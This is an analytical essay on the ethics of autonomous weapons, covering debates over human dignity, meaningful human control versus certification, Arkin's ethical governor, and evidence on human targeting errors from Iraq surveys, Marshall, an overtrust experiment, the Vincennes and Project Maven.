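Respect is also due to the people near the target. Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that this respect can permit or even require the use of autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, while a very advanced autonomous weapon would reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also stop the enemy from committing atrocities. If the soldiers are instead disciplined and would probably obey the law, but the weapon would be more accurate still, he thinks the officer should use it unless there is a strong reason not to.

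Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that sending the machine expresses contempt. He compares this to a university sending a robot to clear rats from a derelict building. Nobody minds that, but many people would object if the robot were hunting human beings. He then distinguishes basic dignity from less basic kinds. Attacking someone's fundamental ability to live a self-directed life violates basic dignity. He argues that failing to protect civilians does this but expressing contempt for combatants does not, so protecting the civilians comes first.

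This is a good argument against an absolute ban, provided that the weapon is more accurate. Kahn's account of what respect requires is less persuasive. He stipulates that a weapon meets the basic standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, attacking only when militarily necessary, targeting no civilians and keeping incidental harm to them as low as possible. This defines respect as a matter of conduct. Heyns and Sparrow's objection applies even to a weapon that meets this standard, so the definition does not answer them.

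Sparrow doubts that a lower death toll settles what we owe to civilians. A unit that deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse itself on the grounds that other units kill three. He thinks we may demand perfect compliance from soldiers because they are able to comply, even if they seldom do. But the comparison assumes that the killings are deliberate or negligent, and they need not be either if a careful commander chose the most accurate weapon available. Sparrow's argument about consent is stronger. Some civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas reportedly preferred American drones to their own army's operations, and people elsewhere might prefer robots to frightened young soldiers. Sparrow replies that this preference is close to coerced, because the people who express it chose neither danger.

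The relation that Sparrow describes would not show in conduct. Two weapons could kill the same people on the same day, one after an officer had considered each person and the other on its own. Accuracy tests would not distinguish the weapons, though an inspector could find out whether an officer had considered the people killed. Improving the machines would therefore not answer the objection, though it may be one that other considerations can outweigh. Heyns himself accepted in his 2013 report to the UN that if robots could be made to follow the law of war better than humans, there might be an obligation to use them.

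## The case that no human element stands in the way

Heyns conceded in one paragraph something close to Heller's whole position. Heller thinks that if a machine could spare civilians whom soldiers would kill, the law of war would require a state to use it, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. He denies that anything in the human soldier stands in the way, and others deny it for different reasons. Some engineers have tried to write a good soldier's restraint into software. Some lawyers and philosophers say that an autonomous weapon makes no decision, so humans have not handed a decision over to it.

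### The soldier in the comparison

According to Heller's 2023 article, critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, masters fear and anger, and does what he meant to do. Heller argues that no such soldier exists, so the machine only has to do better than the soldiers armies actually have. He cites decades of research on how bias, exhaustion and stress distort decisions. In the five-line argument, he denies that the human element, whatever it is, reliably produces the good conduct critics value it for.

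Heller (2025) also thinks the law requires less understanding than critics suppose. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that soldiers can follow the law only because its main rules depend on what they can see. He calls this the law's "machine logic". His point about uniforms is one example. Surrender is another, since a soldier must raise his hands or show a white flag, and wishing the battle were over is not enough.

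This describes war at sea better than a patrol in the Afghan hills. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, and the girl with the goats is another. He expects machines to outperform people fairly soon in the air and at sea, but says that in dense cities this may take decades or never happen. He would permit a weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it.

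Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that no criticism they know of depends on people being mostly good in war. They doubt that a machine can fit into a law of war that flawed people made for flawed people. They add that Heller idealises the machine. One of his figures for machine recognition, 94.78 per cent, came from a company whose software sorts photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories. Another, nearly 95 per cent for spotting guns, came from a promotional video for a detector meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows how a weapon would perform in smoke, against people trying to fool it.

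Heller largely concedes the point about the companies' claims, but he replies that soldiers are hard to test too. No exercise can make a recruit fear death as combat does, whereas a machine feels no fear and can train on far more situations. He is right about fear, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, and an enemy will look for what they left out. Recruits also have about twenty years' experience of children, animals and misunderstandings before an army trains them.

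He also says that his view could be proved false and his critics' view could not, which is only partly true. The prediction that machines will do better "one day" has no date, so no number of failures would refute it. His rule for using the weapons is easier to test, since investigators can check whether a particular weapon meets it on a particular kind of mission. Schwarz and Renic predict that war fought with these weapons will be less humane, which casualty figures could contradict. Those figures could not settle their claim that a machine has no conception of the value of life.

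The two sides disagree most sharply about what would follow if the machines did kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic say it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. But a villager's death is as bad for her whether a person or a machine causes it, so the comparison has some meaning, even if it leaves out something important. Heller admits that he cannot refute someone who thinks death by machine is a greater evil than death by mistake. He can only point out the harm that belief would cause, and he expects most people to reject it. The objection he finds most persuasive is that weapons that spare soldiers and civilians make it easier for democracies to go to war, which has little to do with the human element.

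Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) for a more practical reason. Most armed forces plan to use people and machines together, so an error may belong to neither alone. For example, an analyst may assume that militants often change their phone numbers, a programmer may build that assumption into the software, and an officer may then approve the target it produces. Bo adds that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with those of machines.

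Heller replies that some states will replace soldiers, and points to Ukrainian drones that fly themselves once they have locked on to a target. In mixed teams of soldiers and machines, he wants people in the loop only if the weapon cannot be trusted. But a weapon can rarely be trusted completely. A system may be excellent at recognizing tanks but poor at recognizing tractors, and an army keeps a person in the loop because nobody knows beforehand which recommendation will be bad.

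### Certification instead of control

Many critics would accept autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, proposed three conditions for this control. A person must be fully aware of the situation in the target area, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

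Heller thinks these conditions again assume an ideal soldier, now operating a screen. Operators tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much, and studies have found that experience, teamwork and warnings do not eliminate this tendency. They can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from the ship's combat system that the aircraft was climbing. Operators who watch constantly become overloaded, while those who wait for an alert must go from near-idleness to a life-and-death judgement in seconds. Improving the weapon makes much of this worse, because people check a reliable machine less carefully and cannot follow a fast swarm at all.

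Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification. Before the fighting starts, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Once they have certified and activated it, the weapon attacks without further human approval. The certifiers may be as biased as anyone else, but they can take their time, consult others and sleep before they decide. Heller relies on psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which is less prone to error.

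However, having time to think doesn't guarantee a decent decision. The officials who measured progress in Vietnam by counting bodies worked in offices far from the fighting. A flaw that the certifiers miss can also do more harm than a frightened soldier who misreads a scene and kills the people in front of him, because the flaw is present in every copy of the weapon.

A certificate can also go out of date. The enemy may start using decoys, or families may return to a strip of desert that was empty when the testers approved the weapon. Someone then has to notice the change and withdraw the weapon, which is a form of control. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI weapons in various ways and that useful policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. Certification could be one of those ways, combined with a veto wherever there is time to use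 one. Heller shows that the veto is unreliable. To show that it is worse than having no veto, he would need evidence that supervisors block more good decisions than bad ones, or that having a supervisor makes everyone else careless.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Certifiers need a machine whose limits on force they can inspect. Ronald Arkin designed one at Georgia Tech between 2006 and 2009, with US Army funding, and described it in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its central component is the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to limit their speed. The governor never proposes an attack, but sits between the software that does and the weapons that would carry it out. It works in four steps.

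1. It gathers the evidence: what the sensors have identified, with what confidence, where the target is and what is nearby.
2. It checks the prohibitions. Some come from the law of war and stay in the robot's memory permanently, while others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must require the attack, such as an order to destroy enemy vehicles in a certain zone. If none does, the robot holds fire.
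4. It estimates the harm. It compares the available weapons and firing positions, rejects those that would probably fail or would harm too many civilians, and picks the least harmful of the rest. If it has rejected them all, the robot holds fire.

In the last step, the robot estimates the civilian harm expected from each combination of weapon and firing position. It may fire only if at least one combination is likely enough to work and its expected harm is within the limit for a target of this military importance.

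The third step makes the governor stricter than the law. Although the girl with the goats had become a lawful target, a robot with this software would have shot her only if its orders had required attacks on people who report a patrol's position.

Suppose her reports had reached a mortar team, which then opened fire on Scharre's patrol from a yard beside a farmhouse. An armed drone overhead identifies the mortar and estimates that four people are in the house. Attacking would break no prohibition, because the drone would be aiming at fighters and the house is not a protected site such as a hospital. The drone also has an obligation to attack, because it is under orders to destroy any weapon firing on the patrol. The mission's rules require at least an 80 per cent chance of success. The figures below are invented.

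| Option | Chance of stopping the mortar | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 99% | 4 |
| Small missile | 90% | 1 |
| Gun | 40% | 0.2 |

The gun is too likely to fail. If the limit L is two deaths, the governor rejects the bomb and fires the missile. If L is half a death, it rejects the missile as well, and the drone holds fire while the mortar keeps shelling the Rangers. The outcome therefore depends on L, but neither the software nor the law determines what L should be. Before the mission, a person has to decide how important such a target is and how many civilian deaths it could justify.

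Arkin's design enforces a judgement about proportionality but does not make that judgement itself. Likewise, the governor can apply the rule "do not attack a civilian who is taking no direct part in the fighting", but something else has to determine whether a small girl with a radio understands what she is doing.

With Patrick Ulam, Arkin also gave the robot a simulated form of guilt, a number that starts low, rises whenever an attack does more harm than the robot had predicted, and cannot fall during the mission. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons and eventually of all of them. This works more like a circuit breaker than remorse, and it would be useful if the robot's estimates were going wrong. But it does nothing until someone has been harmed, and it depends on an accurate count of the dead, some of whom may be under rubble. Predicted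 deaths within the permitted limit would not raise the number, even if that limit was too generous.

Arkin's team tested the system only in simulation. In one test, based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. The team did this work before neural networks became good at recognising objects. They largely took recognition for granted and concentrated on the rules that come afterwards.

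Nothing has replaced the governor directly. Networks trained on examples took over the recognition that it had taken for granted, and research on machine behaviour also moved from logical rules towards training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), for instance, researchers at Anthropic had a language model criticise and revise its own answers against principles written in ordinary English. A model trained this way can apply a word like "excessive" to cases nobody listed, but nothing guarantees that it will obey, whereas the governor blocks every attack that its evidence shows to be forbidden. Some engineers therefore still put a separate check, often called a shield, between a learning system and its actions. The Pentagon's directive relies on testing and official approval instead. In 2024 its research agency, DARPA, started a programme called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a situation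 is for an autonomous system and how ready the system is to face it.

### Law without human weakness

Arkin hoped that machines would follow the law better than soldiers do. MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that respect for law is a reason to have machines enforce it. The rule of law means that people live under principles that officials apply impartially, but human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. MacIntosh thinks that if we can build machines without these faults, we ought to automate the law as far as possible, including the law of war.

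MacIntosh imagines an outside power that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it sent to take revenge on a religious enemy. If it instead sent autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself, it might win the war without continuing the cycle of revenge. MacIntosh would ask of a machine only the competence that its role requires, just as nobody expects a detective to be good at choosing juries.

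Many lawyers would object that law is less about following rules than arguing about what ambiguous rules mean. MacIntosh thinks a machine could handle that too. He describes a program that randomly picks one of the interpretations the parties to a case offer, then searches earlier judgments for statements that support it. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. He says "good enough is all that law ever is," so people who didn't know how the program worked might be quite satisfied with its verdicts.

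This example damages his case. The rule of law is supposed to protect people from arbitrary power, and a coin toss with reasons attached afterwards is arbitrary. The losing party should be able to learn what actually decided the outcome. In war, the same method would let chance decide whether to treat someone as a scout or a goatherd, although the law already requires that a person be presumed a civilian when there is doubt.

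MacIntosh's point about impartiality is more persuasive when applied to that presumption. A machine could follow it as carefully the thousandth time as the first, while a soldier who has just lost a friend may not. But enforcing rules consistently is good only if the rules themselves are good.

He acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, so a machine that always obeyed would not fully understand it. He would let a device choose its own behaviour only if it could do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the settings where it is meant to work. He thinks this takes a full moral agent, and that such an agent "must care", with goals of its own and an emotional stake in reaching them. A robot without feelings, he suggests, might be fit to rule us but not to vote with us, since it would have no interests to count. Taken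 at face value, these conditions rule out letting any present machine choose its own behaviour in war, but allow machines to apply human-made rules within a narrow task.

### Whether the machine decides anything

Some defenders think that any autonomous weapon only carries out decisions people have already made. Heller gives the example of a weapon that aims and fires if its camera image matches one in the database with a probability of more than 95 per cent, and otherwise keeps searching. He argues that the people who chose what the weapon would attack have already decided to kill, so the weapon does not make that decision. He quotes the lawyer Tim McFarland, who says that a machine remains an instrument of its developers and users even when nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

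The philosopher Erich Riesen holds a similar view in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He treats the weapon and the people behind it as one extended system. The people decide in advance what counts as surrender and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and only testing can show whether the hardware carries out their judgements reliably. Purves and colleagues had argued that machines lack moral judgement, and Riesen replies that the weapon needs none of its own because people have supplied it.

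If Heller and Riesen are right, a ban on delegating the decision to kill forbids something that never happens. But an officer who approves a category of targets has not yet chosen the girl with the goats as a target. When the weapon selects her, no person has considered her, even if we call the weapon an instrument, so either the weapon has made the choice about her or nobody has.

Schwarz and Renic accept that machines do not decide as people do, but draw the opposite conclusion. A machine that selects targets takes over a role that has always rested on human judgement, and they think this change needs a justification whatever we call the machine's part in it. They find Heller's comparison with torpedoes and mines that sought out submarines inadequate, because the systems that worry them would identify targets from a much broader range of features. Even a soldier who does not know whom he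 will hit when he fires into a suspected position understands what it is to kill someone.

Heller's argument gives them some support. He expects machines to do better because fear and bias will no longer distort judgement in battle. But machines can remove those distortions only by taking over work that a soldier's mind used to do. He could reply that this work is recognition rather than decision, which is plausible for a submarine or a uniform. It is less plausible for the girl, because someone must already have decided how much a child has to understand to count as taking part before she can be recognised as a target.

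Learning systems make the instrument view harder to accept. A person may choose the threshold of 95 per cent, but a weapon that has learned from examples what counts as a match may follow a rule that nobody chose or even knew about. Its makers might well be to blame for the outcome, as a dog's owner may be to blame for a bite, but that doesn't show that they decided on it.

A person's role can also shrink while they still formally hold it. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting that a person using Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour by repeatedly clicking "Accept". Bo uses Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's term "Minotaur warfighting" for combat in which AI directs people.

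If the machine decides nothing, all the responsibility must lie with people, and Riesen welcomes how it would be distributed. He imagines a drone strike on three terrorists that would also kill three civilians. In his example, a lone commander would wrongly approve the strike, and so would a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders who voted on it. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks it is better for many people to carry a little guilt than for one to carry it all, just as it is better for a hundred people to suffer one unit of pain each than for one person to suffer a hundred. Autonomous weapons would similarly move guilt from young soldiers to commanders, companies and governments.

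It is partly fair to relieve a twenty-year-old of guilt for a policy that older people made. But people who each expect to carry an eleventh of the guilt may find it easier to approve. Riesen sees this danger for drone pilots and answers that diffused responsibility cannot change how a machine behaves. Even so, officials could be more willing to send a machine when they share the responsibility.

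### Whether unease is evidence

Schwarz and Renic say that most people's intuition is against Heller on how much human understanding the law requires. A widely shared intuition may be a sign that an argument has missed something, but it deserves less weight if it comes from a mistake about the facts. Experiments on a different life-and-death decision give some idea of how an intuition can combine insight with factual error.

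Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Participants read about a human or AI doctor who had to decide whether to keep a patient, usually unconscious, on life support. They approved less of withdrawing life support when the AI doctor made that decision than when the human doctor did. It made no difference whether the AI made the final decision or only gave a recommendation.

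The gap disappeared when the doctor kept the patient alive, and also when the patient had asked to die and the doctor gave a lethal injection or removed a respirator. The participants therefore weren't applying a rule that machines must never cause a death. Their unease appeared when a machine favoured death for someone who had not asked for it, and almost no one killed by an autonomous weapon would have asked to die. But a hospital patient is not an enemy, and the experiments do not show that people would react the same way to killing on a battlefield.

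Laakasuo and colleagues found that two beliefs partly explained the gap: that the AI was less competent, and that it could not explain itself well. To the extent that unease depends on doubts about competence, a better machine should reduce it, and the unease is not evidence of a barrier in principle. The wish for an explanation is harder to classify. People may want one to help them catch errors, or because they think a patient's family is owed one. A machine that stopped making errors would remove only the first reason.

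Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. Agreement across such different countries makes it unlikely that the unease is merely a local custom, though the same films about killer robots may have influenced people in all of them.

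The public did not oppose military AI in general. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views about the use of force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without it. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous weapon, as one would expect if people objected to delegating the decision to kill rather than to the technology in general.

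The six uses differed in more than their degree of autonomy, so the survey cannot show exactly what people disliked about the last one. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, where people might judge such a weapon by whether it stopped an attack. And Jungherr and colleagues did not ask respondents to suppose that the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Some of those who objected, though not all, would probably have dropped their objection in that case, but the survey cannot show how many.

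## How well humans make the decision to kill

Nobody knows how often soldiers get the decision to kill wrong. An error rate would require a record of every time a soldier could have fired, including the times when holding fire was right, and no army keeps one. The available evidence is less direct and comes from surveys of troops, interviews after battles, laboratory simulations and inquiries into disasters. Heller relies on such evidence when he argues that a machine only has to do better than real soldiers.

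### Soldiers and Marines in Iraq

The survey that Arkin cites is the Office of the Surgeon General (Army)'s *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The commanders of the American-led force in Iraq had asked the Army that year for a fourth study of their troops' mental health. Between late August and early October, a small team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. For the first time, the team asked troops how they treated civilians.

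*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), the Army's summary, reports that about 10 per cent of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

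*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) covers only the soldiers, in more detail, and adds the results of a similar survey in 2007.

| Soldiers who said that they | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
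| would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

These figures are worse than the ones the Pentagon released in 2007. In *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*, Morgan (2007) wrote that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent Iraqi. The 13 per cent for property damage alone is also higher than Harben's figure for property damage and blows together. The analysts may have counted or adjusted the same answers differently. In both sets of figures, a large share of the troops would not commit to reporting a killing. This matters for standing because a soldier can answer for a wrongful killing only if it is discovered, and often the only witnesses are comrades.

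Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated civilians. *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (2013) separates some of these influences. Aggression had the strongest link with unethical conduct, with a standardised coefficient of 0.30. This means that a soldier one standard deviation above average for aggression scored about 0.30 standard deviations higher for unethical conduct, other factors being equal. The coefficient was 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

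These findings give some support to Arkin's hope for machines, which don't get angry. But soldiers who see the most combat probably also search more houses and stop more cars, so they have more opportunities to mistreat someone. Officials told HuffPost that they had picked the units with the most combat exposure, which would make the results worse than the average for the whole force. On the other hand, some respondents may have hidden what they did, even though the survey was anonymous.

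None of these questions was about deciding to kill, which is a larger problem. A soldier who kicks a prisoner has shown cruelty or a lack of self-control, and it is reasonable to worry about how he would use a rifle. But that doesn't show that 10 per cent of soldiers, or any other particular share, would shoot the wrong person.

Warner and colleagues also tested whether training could improve the figures. In the winter of 2007–08, an American general in Iraq had all the soldiers under his command attend ethics training. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from war films. One clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, led into a discussion of how to tell whether a child is a combatant. The team that designed the course had found that earlier writing on military ethics favoured highly ambiguous dilemmas, such as whether to shoot a child who might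 reveal a secret mission, which is almost exactly Scharre's case. Soldiers had much less guidance on the civilians they met every day.

The researchers compared 397 soldiers from one brigade who had answered the 2007 survey with 421 from the same brigade who answered about three months after the training. The share who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and violence in Iraq was falling over the same months, which may explain part of the change. Some soldiers may also have learned which answers their officers wanted. Still, if even half of the improvement was real, the 2006 figures describe soldiers who had been prepared in a particular way, and better preparation could change those figures cheaply.

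### Marshall's riflemen

The troops in Iraq admitted using force they did not need, but S. L. A. Marshall became famous for claiming that most American infantrymen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy in battle. Marshall, a journalist who served as an army historian during the war, made the claim in *Men Against Fire* (1947). According to American Heritage, he put the share who fired at no more than a fifth of the men in any unit, and generally as few as 15 per cent. He blamed the low rate on fear and isolation, but also on an ordinary man's resistance to killing another human being.

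The Army took Marshall seriously. Spiller (1988) quotes his recollection that trainers at several bases adopted new methods in 1948 and 1949 to overcome what he called "weapons inertia". In Korea, Marshall concluded that more than half of the front-line infantry were now firing. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, relied heavily on this account in *On Killing* (1995), where he argued that people have a natural aversion to killing and that armies have learned to train it out of them. Jordan (2002) sets aside whether the figures are accurate, but attributes the rise in Korea to changes in organisation rather than training.

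Marshall's figures are probably worthless. He said they came from interviews with groups of enlisted men soon after a fight. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, who had escorted Marshall to several similar interviews as a lieutenant in Korea in 1953. About half a dozen tired men would sit in a sandbagged bunker for an hour or two while Marshall asked what they had seen and done. He made a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought this was a good way to reconstruct a battle, but he remembered the question of who had fired coming up only incidentally. An army captain who accompanied Marshall in Europe could not recall him ever asking who had fired.

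Marshall's papers contain no statistical analysis. He claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few. When Brennan asked whether the percentages were supportable, Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan could not remember getting a definite answer about how he had reached them. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure for the share of soldiers who fired was probably a guess, chosen because he wanted a dramatic statistic. A reader's letter in American Heritage defends Marshall by citing the unrivalled breadth of his observation, but that breadth gives no basis for a percentage if he rarely asked soldiers whether they had fired.

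Even a reliable count would not have measured reluctance to kill. A rifleman may fail to fire because he sees no target, he fears giving away his position, or his weapon has jammed, as Brennan's carbine did the first time he tried to use it. Brennan also recalled that his men fired fairly consistently on patrol once he told them to.

The evidence that survives is testimony from individuals, like the story of the soldiers at Anzio. George Orwell described a similar moment from the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature. He also said he was a poor shot and was mainly thinking about getting back to his own trench. It would be hard to sort soldiers who hold fire by their reasons, since even one soldier may have several,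 as Orwell did.

Such stories show that some people are reluctant to kill and sometimes act on it, but not that the reluctance is common or that it makes soldiers better at choosing whom to kill. A soldier who could not bring himself to fire at anyone would spare the girl with the goats, but also the gunner shelling his friends.

### Random advice from a robot

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and can count mistakes exactly. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings in succession, each for 650 milliseconds. Four had a tick, marking enemies, and four had a tilde (~), marking civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had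 to remember which symbol it had carried.

After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It had earlier said that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it could not see the images, and it disagreed with the participant half of the time, whether or not the participant was right. The participant then answered again, heard the robot's reaction, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants never learned whether they had been correct.

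To make participants care about the result, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They told participants that letting enemies escape would also cost civilian lives, so that always withdrawing was not a safe choice. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or its projected image. The second was conducted online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42.

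| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time and became around 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's summary for the public, says accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent, but the lower figure seems to cover only the trials in which the robot disagreed. Since people rarely changed an answer the robot supported, accuracy over all the trials was probably nearer 63 per cent in the laboratory and 53 per cent online.

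The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when the robot was a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent when it was a box that displayed its answer as text. Their opinion of its ability mattered more. On a five-point scale, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 and their own at 2.85, and those who thought the robot was better than they were were more likely to change their answers. Participants who kept their answers had been more confident at the start.

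They had good reason to defer, since they were barely more confident than if they had been guessing and believed that their partner saw better. They were wrong about the partner, but the experiment gave them no feedback to correct that belief. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser who guessed at random, so their results cannot show that people trust machines more than they trust other people.

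Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to military target identification and was not particularly stressful, and that the study needs repeating with soldiers, police officers or medics. The task tested memory for an arbitrary symbol, so experience of war or of children would not have helped. Testing students cannot show whether professionals would resist bad advice because they know their equipment's faults, or accept it more readily because they have seen the equipment work.

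People in both experiments may have shown some of the reluctance that Marshall thought he had found. They were less willing to give up a first answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not like to kill, even in a simulation. If this pattern holds in real operations, a faulty machine's advice would be somewhat more likely to dissuade people from a strike than to persuade them to make one.

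Holbrook and colleagues suggest making supervisors think before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in the drone experiment could take as long as they liked to commit to an answer before the robot responded, and this was evidently not enough to prevent overtrust.

### The *Vincennes*

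The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Contratto presents this as a warning about giving computers more authority. In his account, the ship's Aegis combat system, working in a semi-autonomous mode, mistook the airliner for a hostile F-14 fighter, and the crew then authorised it to fire. Heller instead blames the crew for trusting the system too little.

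The navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly supports Heller. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had been warned of a possible air attack. The investigators thought that stress and expectation had led some of the crew to distort what was on their screens.

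The equipment did contribute to the mistake. The crew had also picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport the Airbus had just left, because an operator had not moved his sensor to follow the airliner. The displays gave altitude as a number, so someone had to compare readings under pressure to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An automatic weapon might have held fire if it used the altitude data, but it might have made the same mistake faster if it relied on the military code.

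David Carlson, captain of the nearby American frigate *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. The *Sides* was not in the gunfight, so the difference between Carlson and Will Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, may be due as much to their circumstances as to their judgement.

The inquiry recommended no punishment for Rogers, who had acted on what his crew told him, and the navy later decorated him for his time in command. Rogers could be held responsible for the deaths, as Sparrow requires, but nobody was punished.

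### Eighty targets an hour

The crew of the *Vincennes* had to identify the aircraft themselves, but officers now increasingly check identifications made by software. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps looked at the same images and agreed that the target was a tank, in this case a decommissioned one. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

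Several people were looking at one tank, so this was a real check. Schwarz and Renic cite a rate of 80 targets an hour, which comes from Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024. An operator told her that he could sign off on up to that many with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. This is one man's estimate of his top speed, and it doesn't show how much checking others did before or after him. Still, 45 seconds is more than double the 20 seconds that one of Abraham's sources reported for Lavender.

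The number of targets has grown since. GZERO Media (2026) reports, citing Manson, that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. The military maintains that commanders make every final decision. Manson thinks the process leading to those decisions now moves so fast that people are becoming less able to check it.

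Speed does not have to have this effect. At 45 seconds per target, or 80 an hour, eight people on eight-hour shifts could approve 5,000 targets in a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 104 people, which is not many for a force of that size. Some targets may be gone in ten minutes, but a bridge or a headquarters will usually still be there. For targets like these, a 45-second check is a staffing choice that the machine's speed does not justify.

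The value of a longer look depends on how much a person improves the result. Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, human analysts in US military tests had identified objects correctly about 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. At those rates, an analyst who simply accepted Maven's answer would have made the result worse, as Holbrook's participants did. Maven has changed a great deal in two years and may now be more accurate than the analysts, in which case an analyst who kept overruling it could make the result worse. The tests measured only identification, such as telling a truck from a tree, which is one step in a decision to kill.

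### The average soldier and the good soldier

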